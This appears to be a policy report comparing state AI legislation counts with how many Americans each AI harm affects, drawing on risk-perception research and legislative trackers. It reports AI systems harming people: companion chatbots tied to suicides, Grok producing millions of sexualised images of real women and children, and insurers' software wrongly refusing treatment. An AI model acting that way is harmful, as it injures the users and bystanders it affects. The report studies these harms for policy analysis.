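In *Rating the Risks* (1979), the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein had 110 people rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Fifteen were professional risk experts, and the rest were students, members of a business club and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group. The students and the League members ranked nuclear power first, and the experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' ratings closely followed annual deaths, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the other groups.

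When the researchers asked for the number of deaths in an average year, the students and League members gave nuclear power the lowest figure on the list, so the lay groups had not simply got their facts wrong. They were thinking about what could happen in a disastrous year.

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic traced such judgements to two groups of qualities. People fear a risk more if it is dreadful, meaning it could kill many at once, is unfairly distributed or is beyond their control. They also fear it more if it is new, hard to observe or slow to show its effects. Slovic thought this idea of risk was richer than the experts' and deserved respect. He also pointed out that an accident can matter because of what people learn from it. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody outright, but it suggested that the operators did not understand their own reactor.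 Legislators may likewise learn something about a chatbot from one death after months of conversation with it that they would not learn from a count of deaths.

Legal critics used similar arguments against ranking by risk after the EPA published *Unfinished Business*. Donald Hornstein, a law professor, argued in *Reclaiming Environmental Law* (1992) that comparing risks looks technical but hides moral choices. A total of expected deaths doesn't show whether a danger is spread across the country or concentrated in one town, or whether people accepted it or a company imposed it on them. Ranking also draws attention to the size of each risk and away from its causes, though removing a cause may be cheaper than managing the danger indefinitely.

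Experts and activists debated the question at a conference that led to the book *Worst Things First?* (1994), edited by Adam Finkel and Dominic Golding. The sociologist Robert Bullard wanted the government to start with the communities that already had the most pollution, many of them poor or black. The biologist Barry Commoner wanted it to prevent pollution by changing how factories make things, rather than rank the damage afterwards. An agency can combine these proposals with risk ranking more easily than the debate suggests, by asking which dangers are largest, who bears them and what causes them.

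In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating defends the many American safety standards that demand more precaution than cost-benefit analysis would justify. Keating argues that avoiding serious physical harm comes before providing benefits, because such harm leaves people less able to pursue what they want from life. This argument would support strict rules on an AI system that can injure people, even if the rules made the system less useful to everyone else.

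### When fear leads to neglect

The law professor Cass Sunstein accepted part of Slovic's case in *Risk and Reason* (2002). If people object to a risk because it is unfair or because they had no choice about it, a government should listen. But much public fear is not based on such principles. People call flying involuntary and driving voluntary, for example, although nobody forces them onto a plane. Attention given to a frightening risk is also not available for a dull one that kills more people.

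When a harm stirs strong feelings, people can respond to it in almost the same way whether it is likely or unlikely. In an experiment that Sunstein relies on, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked students what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 if the chance of a shock was 1% and only $10 if it was 99%. When the threat was losing $20, the typical answers were $1 and $18. Misjudging risks in this way can lead to deaths. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans than usual died on the roads in the year after the September 11, 2001 attacks because they drove to avoid flying.

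People are also bad at responding to the number of victims. Desvousges and colleagues asked people in Atlanta in the early 1990s how much their households would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The test was less fair than it looks, because respondents also read that even the largest number was only about 2% of the bird population.

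*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), by David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, including Slovic, reported a similar result for human lives. The researchers asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Respondents seem to have judged the grant by the share of victims saved, so each life counted for less when more people were in danger.

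The evidence that people are more willing to help a single named victim is weaker than its fame suggests. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid students $5 for an unrelated task and then invited them to give some of it to charity. In one experiment with 159 students, those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. Lee and Feeley (2016) pooled 41 such results and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping.

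Maier, Wong and Feldman then repeated parts of the 2007 study online with 1,004 people and found no effect. The donations were hypothetical, which may have made a difference, but the sample was several times larger than the original. Participants gave about as much to one child as to millions, which still supports the idea that people neglect numbers. A named victim could still have an effect in politics, because a grieving parent can give interviews, testify and meet legislators, and laboratory studies of donations don't measure the effect of those activities.

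Slovic himself has come to distrust some of these feelings. In *"If I Look at the Mass I Will Never Act"* (2007), he argued that people go numb when the victims of genocide are numerous, and that laws and institutions must therefore make governments respond. His two positions are compatible, because the public may be right to care about consent and control and still need someone to take the number of deaths into account.

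### Which AI issues would come first

Anyone who thinks that small losses, however many, can't outweigh grave ones would address suicides linked to companion chatbots, and insurers' software that refuses urgent treatment, before software that raises shoppers' prices by a few dollars. They could not justify making labels on customer-service chatbots the first priority by pointing to the millions of people who use them. Hiring software would be a high priority only if it repeatedly kept the same people out of work.

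Catastrophic AI risk is harder for them to rank. Extinction would be the gravest possible loss to each person, but on the lower forecast in the 2022 tournament, a given American's chance of dying from it in a given year is about one in 20,000. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, treats it as obvious that enough minor harms can outweigh a low enough risk of death. If so, a government that refuses to add up small harms still has to estimate the probability of extinction.

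Concern for people who can't protect themselves supports early action on chatbots for children and on software that makes decisions about bail, benefits or dementia care. It gives little support to protecting film studios' copyrights or shielding well-paid professionals from competition first. It also wouldn't justify a legislature stopping once it had addressed the risks to children.

If lawmakers should respect the public's fears, the case is strongest for work on catastrophic risk, which people dread and can't control, and for rules on AI decisions that employers or governments impose without consent. It is weaker for restricting tools that adults choose for themselves and can easily give up. Sunstein's objection also limits how far lawmakers should defer to these fears. If voters worried about an AI danger only because they thought it was a hundred times more common than it is, legislators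 should tell them the correct figure before passing a law.

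## Which AI subjects get bills and which get laws

American states passed 144 AI laws in 2025 according to one tracker, 159 according to another and at most 20 according to a third. Each count is correct by its own criteria, which differ because law firms, lobbyists, universities and privacy specialists keep these lists for different purposes. What a list leaves out changes which subjects seem to get the most attention.

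### What each tracker counts

MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for paying clients, has the broadest definition of AI legislation. It includes task forces, budgets for AI education, self-driving vehicles and facial recognition, according to the firm's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 1,208 bills, with at least one in every state, and 144 laws.

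*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a report for the Future of Privacy Forum, covers only bills likely to change what companies have to do. It leaves out bills that mention AI in passing, changes to criminal law, and most bills on elections, housing, agriculture, job training and public education. It includes 210 bills from 42 states. Twenty had passed both chambers by October 2025, but nine of these still needed a governor's signature. Governor Newsom vetoed three of the nine: the chatbot bill AB 1064, a bill on digital copies of real people, and a bill on employers' use of automated decisions. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) records the first two vetoes. MultiState lists the other six bills as law, so 17 of the 210 were enacted.

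Leaving out criminal law has the largest effect. Of MultiState's 144 laws, 67 restrict *deepfakes*, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, and many such laws create a crime or let victims sue. The Future of Privacy Forum's list omits nearly all the laws on deepfakes, the subject with the most laws.

*State Technology Policy Report 2025*, by Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues for New York University's Center on Technology Policy, counts 159 AI laws among 345 technology laws. The centre counts data centre laws separately and found another 37 by the end of the year. The National Conference of State Legislatures found over 1,000 AI bills and about 100 enacted or adopted measures, according to the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* (2025).

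| Tracker, for 2025 | What it includes | Bills | Laws | Enactment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | Almost anything related to AI | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
| National Conference of State Legislatures | AI bills, including studies and budgets | 1,033 | about 100 | about 10% |
| Gluck and colleagues | Bills likely to affect companies | 210 | 17, after vetoes | 8% |
| Brennen and colleagues | AI laws, with data centres separate | no total | 159, plus 37 | none |

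Trackers disagree even when they look for similar laws. MultiState says 28 of its 144 laws put duties on private companies that build or use AI, a category close to the one Gluck and colleagues tracked, yet only 13 laws appear on both lists. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) includes laws in Maryland, Nebraska and Texas that limit health insurers' use of AI to refuse treatment, none of which is among the Future of Privacy Forum's 17. A researcher who used only the shorter list would conclude that states had ignored insurers that year.

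Counts of bills have the same problem. The National Conference tracked 589 private-sector AI bills in 2025, according to *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), a summary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But Gluck and colleagues classified the National Conference's AI bills and found only 295 that imposed a duty on industry.

Enactment rates can also understate how often proposals become law. In New York and several other states, legislators often introduce the same proposal in both chambers as separate bills, and at most one becomes law. MultiState counts each New York pair as two bills when introduced but as one law when passed. Even if every paired proposal became law, the enactment rate for those bills would be only 50%.

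### From 2023 to the end of 2026

State legislators introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, 635 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025, by MultiState's count. The number of laws rose from 99 in 2024 to 144 in 2025, but the enactment rate fell from 16% to 12%. Part of the drop may be due to the calendar, since most states have two-year sessions that begin in odd-numbered years, and 23 states let unfinished bills from 2025 carry over into 2026. In *Six Years of Proposed AI Legislation Across the US States*, Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn found nearly 900 bills from 2019 to 2024, of which 142 passed, also about 16%.

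The number of AI bills introduced kept growing in 2026. Legislators had introduced over 800 by March 20, according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026), and over 1,500 by August, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Both groups are wary of regulation, which gives them some reason to emphasise large numbers, although the first figure comes from the National Conference.

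The number of AI laws did not grow with the number of bills. Brennen counted 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. Four states, including Texas, held no regular session in 2026, so the decline may not be a response to Trump's order against state AI laws. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) reports that Texas considered 41 bills on the five most common AI topics in 2025 and passed more than a quarter of them. That is at least 11 laws, so the absence of Texas alone could account for almost all of the decline of 12.

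About a quarter of 2025's AI laws came after July 1. If the same share holds for 2026, the year will end with roughly 143 AI laws. Several important laws did come late, including two chatbot laws that Newsom signed on September 10 and an Illinois law requiring outside audits of companies that build the most capable AI models. In December, the technology trade association CCIA (2026) reported that nearly every state with a session that year had considered AI legislation.

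### Bills and laws on six subjects

Many AI bills have little to do with the products that most people use. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* found that the most common topic, with 223 bills, was how government agencies buy, use and oversee AI. The National Conference's largest category was health, at 13% of its AI bills, just ahead of government use. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that the biggest targets of 2025 bills were sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, with 53 bills between them. The top subject varies partly because some trackers divide subjects more finely than others.

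No single tracker covers all six subjects in the table below. Gluck and colleagues supply the bill figures for chatbots, automated decisions and frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time). Their published percentages are consistent with a total of about 239 rather than 210, probably because some bills have more than one label. The figures for energy and work are percentages of the National Conference's 1,033 bills.

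| Subject | Bills in 2025 | Laws in 2025 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | About 9, on all chatbots | 2 | About 126 bills on all chatbots; 14 laws by July 1 |
| Sexual deepfakes | 53, including child abuse material | Up to 67, the total for all deepfakes | More laws, but no separate total |
| Automated decisions | About 51: 28 general, 23 on employment | At least 5, of which 3 on health insurers | At least 6 laws on health insurers by July 1 |
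| Data-centre costs | About 17, on AI and energy | 37, on data centres of every kind | 28 laws by July 1, many with new restrictions |
| Job loss | About 50, on all effects on work | 1, limited to state agencies | No separate total |
| Frontier models | About 7 | 2 | 1 full law, in Illinois |

The bills and laws in this table can't be divided to get a passage rate because the counts come from different trackers. The count of 67 deepfake laws exceeds the 53 bills because it comes from a broader tracker and includes fakes of politicians. Deepfake bills still clearly become law unusually often. Even if every bill that the National Conference labelled as being about criminal use, elections or child abuse material were about deepfakes, they would make up 16% of its AI bills, while deepfakes account for 46% of MultiState's AI laws. Deepfakes were already well ahead in 2024, when states passed 36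 laws against AI-generated intimate images, according to *Five AI policy takeaways from the new Stanford HAI Index Report* (2025).

Chatbots had the fastest growth of any subject in the table, going from two laws to fourteen within a year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) found nearly 126 bills in 37 states, about fourteen times as many as its staff had labelled as chatbot bills in 2025. That overstates the increase, because the earlier count left out some types of bill. According to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026), SB 1119, which Newsom signed in September, is the only law in the country that requires companies to assess the risks of companion chatbots to children and submit to independent audits.

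Bills on automated decisions show the opposite pattern. In 2025, 19 general bills on high-risk decisions never moved past introduction. Brennen and colleagues report that legislators introduced dozens of comprehensive bills against algorithmic discrimination that year and that every one failed. Virginia's came closest, but the governor vetoed it. The general rules that passed amended older laws. Connecticut, for instance, amended its data-privacy law to require assessments of automated decisions.

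Legislators were more willing to regulate AI in a single industry. Maryland's law stops insurers from using AI as the sole basis for denying health care, and Nebraska and Texas have similar laws. No law on MultiState's 2025 list of company duties regulates how private employers hire. The trackers don't list rules on software that decides public benefits as a separate subject, probably because those rules fall under their headings for government use.

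Job loss has the weakest legislative record. Around 50 bills in 2025 dealt with AI's effects on work, but that count includes bills on software that monitors or assesses employees. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa describe one law on displacement, a New York statute that requires state agencies to ensure their employees don't lose their jobs because of AI, but doesn't protect workers at private companies. In 2026, California's legislature passed a bill to stop employers from firing people based solely on a computer's decision. It would protect workers from bad decisions by software, but not from being replaced by it.

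Most of the 37 data-centre laws of 2025 extended tax breaks to the industry. Because the count includes both subsidies and restrictions, it is a poor measure of how strongly lawmakers responded to rising electricity bills. States also adopted new restrictions in 2026. Oklahoma required electricity companies to design rates under which large customers such as data centres pay the costs they cause, and Idaho limited the sources of water that data centres may use for cooling. Maine's legislature went further and passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it.

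Few bills address frontier models, but a high share of them become law. In 2025, California and New York enacted two of only about seven such bills nationwide, and both laws require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Seven bills are too few to support a general claim. The two states also had unusual reasons to act, since California is home to most of the leading developers and its legislature had already passed a stricter bill in 2024, which Governor Newsom vetoed.

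### Which kinds of bill pass

Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, tested whether some kinds of AI bill succeed more often than others. They used 386 bills from all 50 states that the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, had tracked up to October 20, 2025. They grouped about 20 categories of bill into three themes:

- *Responsible governance*, which covers rules and institutions for government. 44 of the 114 bills passed, or 38.6%.
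- *Transparency and trust*, the largest group, which includes disclosure rules. 15.5% passed.
- *Protection of the individual*, which includes bills on health care decisions. This group had the lowest rate.

These figures mean that between 66 and 86 of the 386 bills had passed. Governance bills made up less than a third of all the bills but at least half of those that became law. Denford and colleagues suspect that governance bills pass easily because they build ordinary institutions and meet little ideological resistance. By this measure, legislatures have been much more willing to organise their own use of AI than to settle disputes between companies and the people those companies affect.

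But the low rate for protecting individuals may partly come from missing data. *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025), the first paper in the same series, found that sexual deepfakes and child abuse material had the most bills of any subject, but none of those bills had become law. MultiState counted 65 laws on deepfakes by November. Laws on political deepfakes and bills signed after the paper's count could explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it. If the Brookings tracker missed many of these laws, the true rate for protecting individuals is higher, perhaps much higher, than Denford and colleagues found.

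The way unfinished bills are counted is a bigger problem. About 80% of the transparency bills were counted as "active" in October, when most legislatures had gone home. Those bills could still pass in 2026 in states that carry bills over, but most of the others were about to die without a vote. Only 6 of the 114 governance bills had formally failed, so a comparison of passed and failed bills would rest on very few cases.

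Denford and colleagues also studied which states pass AI bills, using qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions shared by states with the same result. The six conditions were income, success in reducing poverty, workforce skills, the business environment, the governor's party and the way the state usually votes. Because so few bills had passed, they looked for combinations associated with bills *not* passing. A weak business environment had the strongest association, followed by a less skilled workforce. Rich, Democratic-leaning states also tended not to pass AI bills.

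The six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, but there are only 50 states, so many combinations describe one state or none. A few different results could change the pattern. Denford and colleagues also give opposite reasons for similar outcomes. States with few technology businesses supposedly lack the outside pressure to pass a bill, while rich states may have technology industries strong enough to stop one. Both could be true, but they present the second as speculation. None of the six conditions measures how many people an AI system affects or how badly, so the study can't test whether legislators respond to either.

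### AI bills compared with other bills

MultiState says that less than 15% of all state bills become law on average. *2026 State Session Recap Report* (van Erven, 2026), written for the legislative data company FiscalNote, gives a higher figure of 19.5% in the median state. It covers every bill in all 50 states and Washington, DC, up to August 17. The 12% rate for AI bills in 2025 looks low compared with FiscalNote's figure.

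The median is the wrong comparison, though, because it gives Wyoming's 260 bills the same weight as New Jersey's 9,742. Van Erven's figures for all states add up to 19,832 laws from 122,588 bills, or 16%. Some of the remaining four-point gap arises because many of van Erven's totals cover two years of a session, while MultiState's AI figure tracks 2025 bills only until December. AI bills are also common in New York, where just 9% of all bills became law. So AI bills may pass slightly less often than bills on other subjects, or just as often.

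Van Erven argues that lawmakers introduce far more digital bills than they enact. In the 15 states that passed the most laws, only 2.1% of laws were on digital policy, which includes AI, privacy and online platforms. But according to the same report, between 20% and 36% of the bills on each topic passed in those states. At least a fifth of the digital bills must therefore have passed, so legislators introduced at most about 1,000 of them, compared with 11,859 bills on social policy, which includes education, housing and crime.

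The small number of digital laws reflects a small number of digital bills. The count of digital bills leaves out California and classifies a bill about AI in hiring as employment policy, so it understates the attention that AI gets. But even MultiState's generous total of 1,208 AI bills is about 1% as large as van Erven's total for all subjects.

### What Congress has passed

Congress debated 107 AI bills in 2024, by MultiState's count. Only about 2% of all bills have become law in recent Congresses, and at that rate about two of the 107 would become law. A small number of federal AI laws is therefore weak evidence that Congress cares less about AI than about other subjects.

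The main exception is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2. In its presentation, the law firm FKKS singles it out from dozens of federal bills on subjects from deepfakes to chatbots, very few of which became law. Congress thus passed a major AI law on the same subject that had the most state laws.

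In 2026 federal bills got further without becoming law. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act in the spring (Orrick, *AI Law Center*, 2026). As introduced, that bill would have banned companion chatbots for minors. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation* (2026) reports that Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law when most state sessions were ending. In September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The same month, leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump, which will not appear in counts of laws.

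Congress has also put sections on the military's use of AI into recent defence authorisation acts, which a count of AI bills can easily miss.

### What a bill is worth

A legislator can benefit from introducing a bill even if it never passes. The political scientist David Mayhew, in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), called this *position-taking*, which means making a public statement that voters will like, whether or not it changes policy. The sponsor of a bill to protect children from chatbots gets a good press release the day it is introduced, and can blame the committee if the bill dies there.

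Brennen and colleagues predicted that 2026, an election year, might bring many bills meant more for campaign speeches than for enactment, particularly on the dangers of AI to children. They were right about the number of bills. But by July, states had already passed chatbot laws amounting to 11% of the year's chatbot bills, close to the usual rate for AI. Even if most sponsors introduced these bills only for show, legislatures were still passing them.

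Position-taking is a more plausible explanation of the difference between the parties, though not the only one. Democrats sponsored 75% of the bills that Gluck and colleagues tracked in 2025 but only 60% of those that passed. Republicans sponsored 25% and 41%, so their bills were about twice as likely to pass. Some Democrats may have introduced bills they knew would fail, to show where they stood. But Democrats also tried to regulate companies more often, while Republicans favoured bills on liability protection and government use, which meet less opposition.

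A failed bill can also be an early version of a later law, as California's vetoed bills on frontier models and chatbots were. Counting only laws would miss the first year of each effort, when legislators did much of the arguing.

Laws can be symbolic too. Utah's AI Policy Act makes clear that a person who commits fraud with AI is still guilty of fraud, and when the legislature extended the act in 2025, MultiState counted the extension as another law. Oregon passed a law to stop anything that isn't human from calling itself a registered nurse. MultiState's total gives that law the same weight as California's SB 53, which makes the largest AI developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. SB 53 applies to companies whose models people use all over the world, so it probably matters more than ten laws like Oregon's.

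The number of AI laws can increase even when lawmakers weaken protections. In 2025, Utah passed a law that narrowed its requirement to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and Gluck and colleagues correctly list it among the year's AI laws. Colorado passed only four AI laws in 2024, fewer than several less ambitious states, but one of them was the broadest in the country. In 2026, Colorado replaced that law with a weaker one, which adds another law to the state's total.

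Scoring each law for breadth would deal with some of these problems, but someone would have to choose the scores, and a law as broad as Colorado's would score highly even though it never took effect.

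## People affected by each AI issue compared with the laws passed on it

In 2025 American states passed more AI laws on deepfakes than on any other subject, and only one narrow law on job loss. If legislators had been following the number of people affected, deepfakes would affect the most people and job loss very few. Checking this requires knowing how many people each issue exposes and how many it seriously harms. The evidence ranges from a good government survey to rough guesses, and is weakest on the number seriously harmed.

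### Companion chatbots

The best figures on companion chatbots cover teenagers. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, Common Sense Media's survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025, found that 72% had tried an AI companion. Of those surveyed, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one every day, according to the California School Boards Association's summary, *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. The United States has about 21.5 million people of that age, so roughly 15 million had tried a companion and nearly 3 million used one daily.

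Counting all children who use AI gives a much larger number. Common Sense Media (2026) later found that 86% of children aged 9 to 17 use AI of some kind, which would be more than 30 million. But that includes children who use it for help with schoolwork, and the chatbot laws have little to do with that use.

The most useful figures for adults come from OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in them. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the technology newsletter Platformer, so these shares represent about 1.2 million, 1.2 million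 and 560,000 people a week, respectively. The three numbers can't be added because some users belong to more than one group.

These are worldwide totals. If 15% of the users were American, which is only an assumption, ChatGPT had about 120 million American users a week, and about 180,000 of them showed signs of suicidal planning.

The 180,000 figure is not a count of people harmed by a chatbot, because more than three million American adults make a suicide plan in a typical year and many of them would be using ChatGPT anyway. ChatGPT may have helped some of them, since OpenAI trains its models to direct people in crisis to helplines. The measurement is also uncertain. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch most of the rare conversations it is looking for. When it asked clinicians to judge whether ChatGPT's replies in such conversations were acceptable, they agreed with one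 another only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI's tests don't measure how often a user in danger gets a reply that makes things worse, which is the rate that matters for harm. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its automated grader found 91% of the new model's replies acceptable, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI picked conversations that its models were likely to get wrong, so the 9% failure rate is probably higher than the rate in ordinary use. Chatbots have therefore seriously harmed somewhere between the few dozen Americans whose families have gone to court or to the press and some unknown part of the 180,000. The worst of these harms is death, which is as severe as any outcome on the list.

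### Sexual deepfakes

Surveys of deepfake victims are better because respondents report directly on something that was done to them. In the National Center for Health Statistics' *Round 2 Topic*, a survey of 7,406 US adults in October and November 2023, 1.3% (margin of error 1.0% to 1.7%) said that someone had at some point created or shared fake pornographic images of them without their consent. In a population of about 260 million adults, that is about 3.4 million people, with a range of 2.6 to 4.4 million.

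The rate was the same for men and women, contrary to the usual picture of this abuse. It was much higher for people below the poverty line (3.8%) than for those with at least twice that income (0.9%). The figure could be too high for AI because the survey also covered images made without it, so someone who pasted a face onto a nude photograph in 2009 would count. It could also be too low because the survey took place before apps that "undress" people were as widespread as they are now.

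Two surveys of teenagers roughly agree on how many have been targeted by deepfake nudes, and a third differs. Thorn, a child-protection organisation, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) and found that 6% had been the target of a deepfake nude. The rate was about the same among those under 18, which implies around 1.3 million teenagers. Thorn thinks this is an undercount, because many victims never learn that an image exists. Only 24 respondents admitted making deepfake nudes, and about a quarter of them said they had never shown the images to anyone.

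Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,314 teenagers. Of these, 44% had seen sexual content they believed was AI-generated, and 11% of that group had seen such content depicting themselves. That is about 5% of all teenagers, or about a million people. A few of them may have made the images themselves.

A much higher figure comes from a *PLOS One* study of 557 teenagers, which Particle.news' *Over Half of U.S. Teens Have Used AI for Sexualized Images* summarises. In the study, 36.3% said someone had made such an image of them without consent, which would mean nearly 8 million teenagers. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference. The researchers must have reached different teenagers or asked something different. The lower figures deserve more weight because two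 separate surveys with different questions produced nearly the same number. Adding Thorn's 1.3 million teenagers to the 3.4 million adults gives 4.7 million people.

None of these surveys covers the Grok episode. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women and children to show them undressed, in bikinis or in sexual poses. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok had publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gave the period as nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified 65% of a sample of 20,000 Grok images as sexualised. That share of the 4.6 million images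 Grok made in the period is about 3 million, including images of men and children.

Those totals count images, and users could have made hundreds of images of the same woman. If each woman appeared in ten images on average, 1.8 million images would depict 180,000 women worldwide. So the episode adds less to the American count than the headlines suggest, but it is good evidence that one company's decision can change the scale of the problem within days.

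The harm varies greatly in severity. Victims report anxiety, depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts, according to Common Sense Media. Fowler's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them* retells the case of an Iowa student whom boys had targeted along with about 50 classmates. The boys' glances in the hallways disturbed her so much that she eventually switched to online school. But the 4.7 million also include people who found out years later, or who blocked the sender and forgot about it.

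### Decisions about insurance, benefits and jobs

TechTonic Justice's *Inescapable AI* estimates that AI helps decide some basic aspect of life for essentially all 92 million low-income Americans, meaning everyone with an income below twice the federal poverty line. TechTonic Justice, an advocacy group, reached the figure by working out how many low-income people take part in each programme or market where such software is in use:

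| Programme or market | Low-income people exposed |
|---|---|
| Medicaid, health insurance for people on low incomes | 73 million |
| Food assistance | 42 million |
| Rental housing | 39.8 million |
| Low-wage work, including hiring and pay | at least 32.4 million |
| Private health insurance | 30.6 million |
| Medicare Advantage, private plans mostly for people over 65 | 16.5 million |
| Child welfare investigations | at least 72,000 children |

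The rows overlap heavily, since one person can be on Medicaid, receive food assistance and rent a flat. In these rows, the number of people exposed has little to do with how severe the harm can be. The smallest group is families scored by software that estimates how likely a child is to be neglected, and they face one of the worst outcomes because they may lose the child.

The 92 million figure overcounts some people and leaves out others. TechTonic Justice uses a broad definition of AI that includes older eligibility software, and its count for disability benefits includes systems that the government had only planned. A person can also be enrolled in a programme for years without software making an important decision about them. The estimate leaves out everyone with a higher income, many of whom also apply for jobs and need their insurer's approval for an operation.

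TechTonic Justice describes the harms, such as lost home care and false accusations of fraud, but doesn't count the people who suffer them. Insurance records allow a partial estimate. Many American health plans require *prior authorisation*, which means that the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient gets it. Medicare Advantage plans decided nearly 53 million such requests in 2024 and refused about 4.1 million, according to Smart Insurance AI (2026), a blog that cites research by the health policy organisation KFF. PHTI's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026) reports that patients or their doctors appeal 12% of Medicare Advantage refusals, and that 82% of those appeals succeed. Multiplying the numbers gives

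4.1 million × 0.12 × 0.82 ≈ 400,000

refusals a year that turn out to be wrong, or at least that the plan does not stand by. If the refusals nobody appealed were wrong just as often, the total would be about 3.4 million. That is probably too many, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

Even the 400,000 figure is hard to use, because it counts requests, of which one patient may make several, and includes refusals in which AI played no part. *Medicare Advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, from CHLPI, a health law centre at Harvard, cites a congressional report which found that refusal rates at UnitedHealthcare, CVS and Humana rose significantly after the companies used AI more. The timing suggests that AI contributed, but an insurer that already wanted to refuse more requests might well have bought software to help it do so. The harm from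 wrongful refusals also varies, from a lost week and some phone calls to delayed urgent treatment or the loss of a family's savings.

None of these sources gives even a partial count of the people harmed by AI in benefits and hiring. Automated decisions affect more Americans than chatbots for teenagers or sexual deepfakes do, but hardly anyone who loses out knows that software was involved, so surveys like Thorn's couldn't count them. A legislator who wanted to deal with the most harmful problem first therefore couldn't compare the available figures on teenage deepfake victims with the number of applicants a faulty hiring program has kept out of work.

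### Electricity bills, young workers and catastrophe

Data centres raise electricity bills mainly because they need extra power plants and lines, and electricity companies spread the cost over all their customers. The effect is clearest in the region served by PJM, a grid operator covering about 67 million people in thirteen states and Washington, DC. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the region's costs for reserving power-plant capacity in the year from June 2025 to data centres. That is about $140 per person, though businesses pay a large part of it. Bills have risen in other regions too, so more than 67 million people are exposed. The increase is an irritation for most households, but it is serious for those already behind on their bills, whose electricity the company may cut off.

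Economists disagree about whether AI has harmed young workers at all. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, and the gap was larger in later versions of their study. Around 12.5 million Americans of that age have jobs. If a fifth of them, or 2.5 million, work in highly exposed occupations, a 13% fall would be a little over 300,000 jobs. But some of those people will have found other work, and Yale University's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption to the labour market as a whole, so a reasonable range for the number of people harmed starts at zero. Any harm that does occur can last, because people who start their careers in a bad job market tend to earn less for about ten years.

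A catastrophe caused by a frontier model could affect all 340 million Americans, but so far no such catastrophe has harmed any of them. The only estimate of harm is 17,000 to 130,000 expected deaths a year, which is based on 2022 forecasts rather than a survey of victims.

### Laws per million people

The table compares these estimates with the laws that states enacted between January 2025 and July 1, 2026. The deepfake count covers only 2025 and includes laws on non-sexual deepfakes, and the data centre count includes laws on tax breaks.

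| Issue | People exposed | People seriously harmed | Severity at worst | Laws | Laws per million exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | 4.7 million depicted | Some part of 4.7 million | Lasting trauma | At least 67 | 14 |
| Data-centre costs | 67 million | Assumed few | Loss of electricity | 65 | 1.0 |
| Companion chatbots | 15 million teenagers | From dozens to part of 180,000 | Death | 16 | 1.0 |
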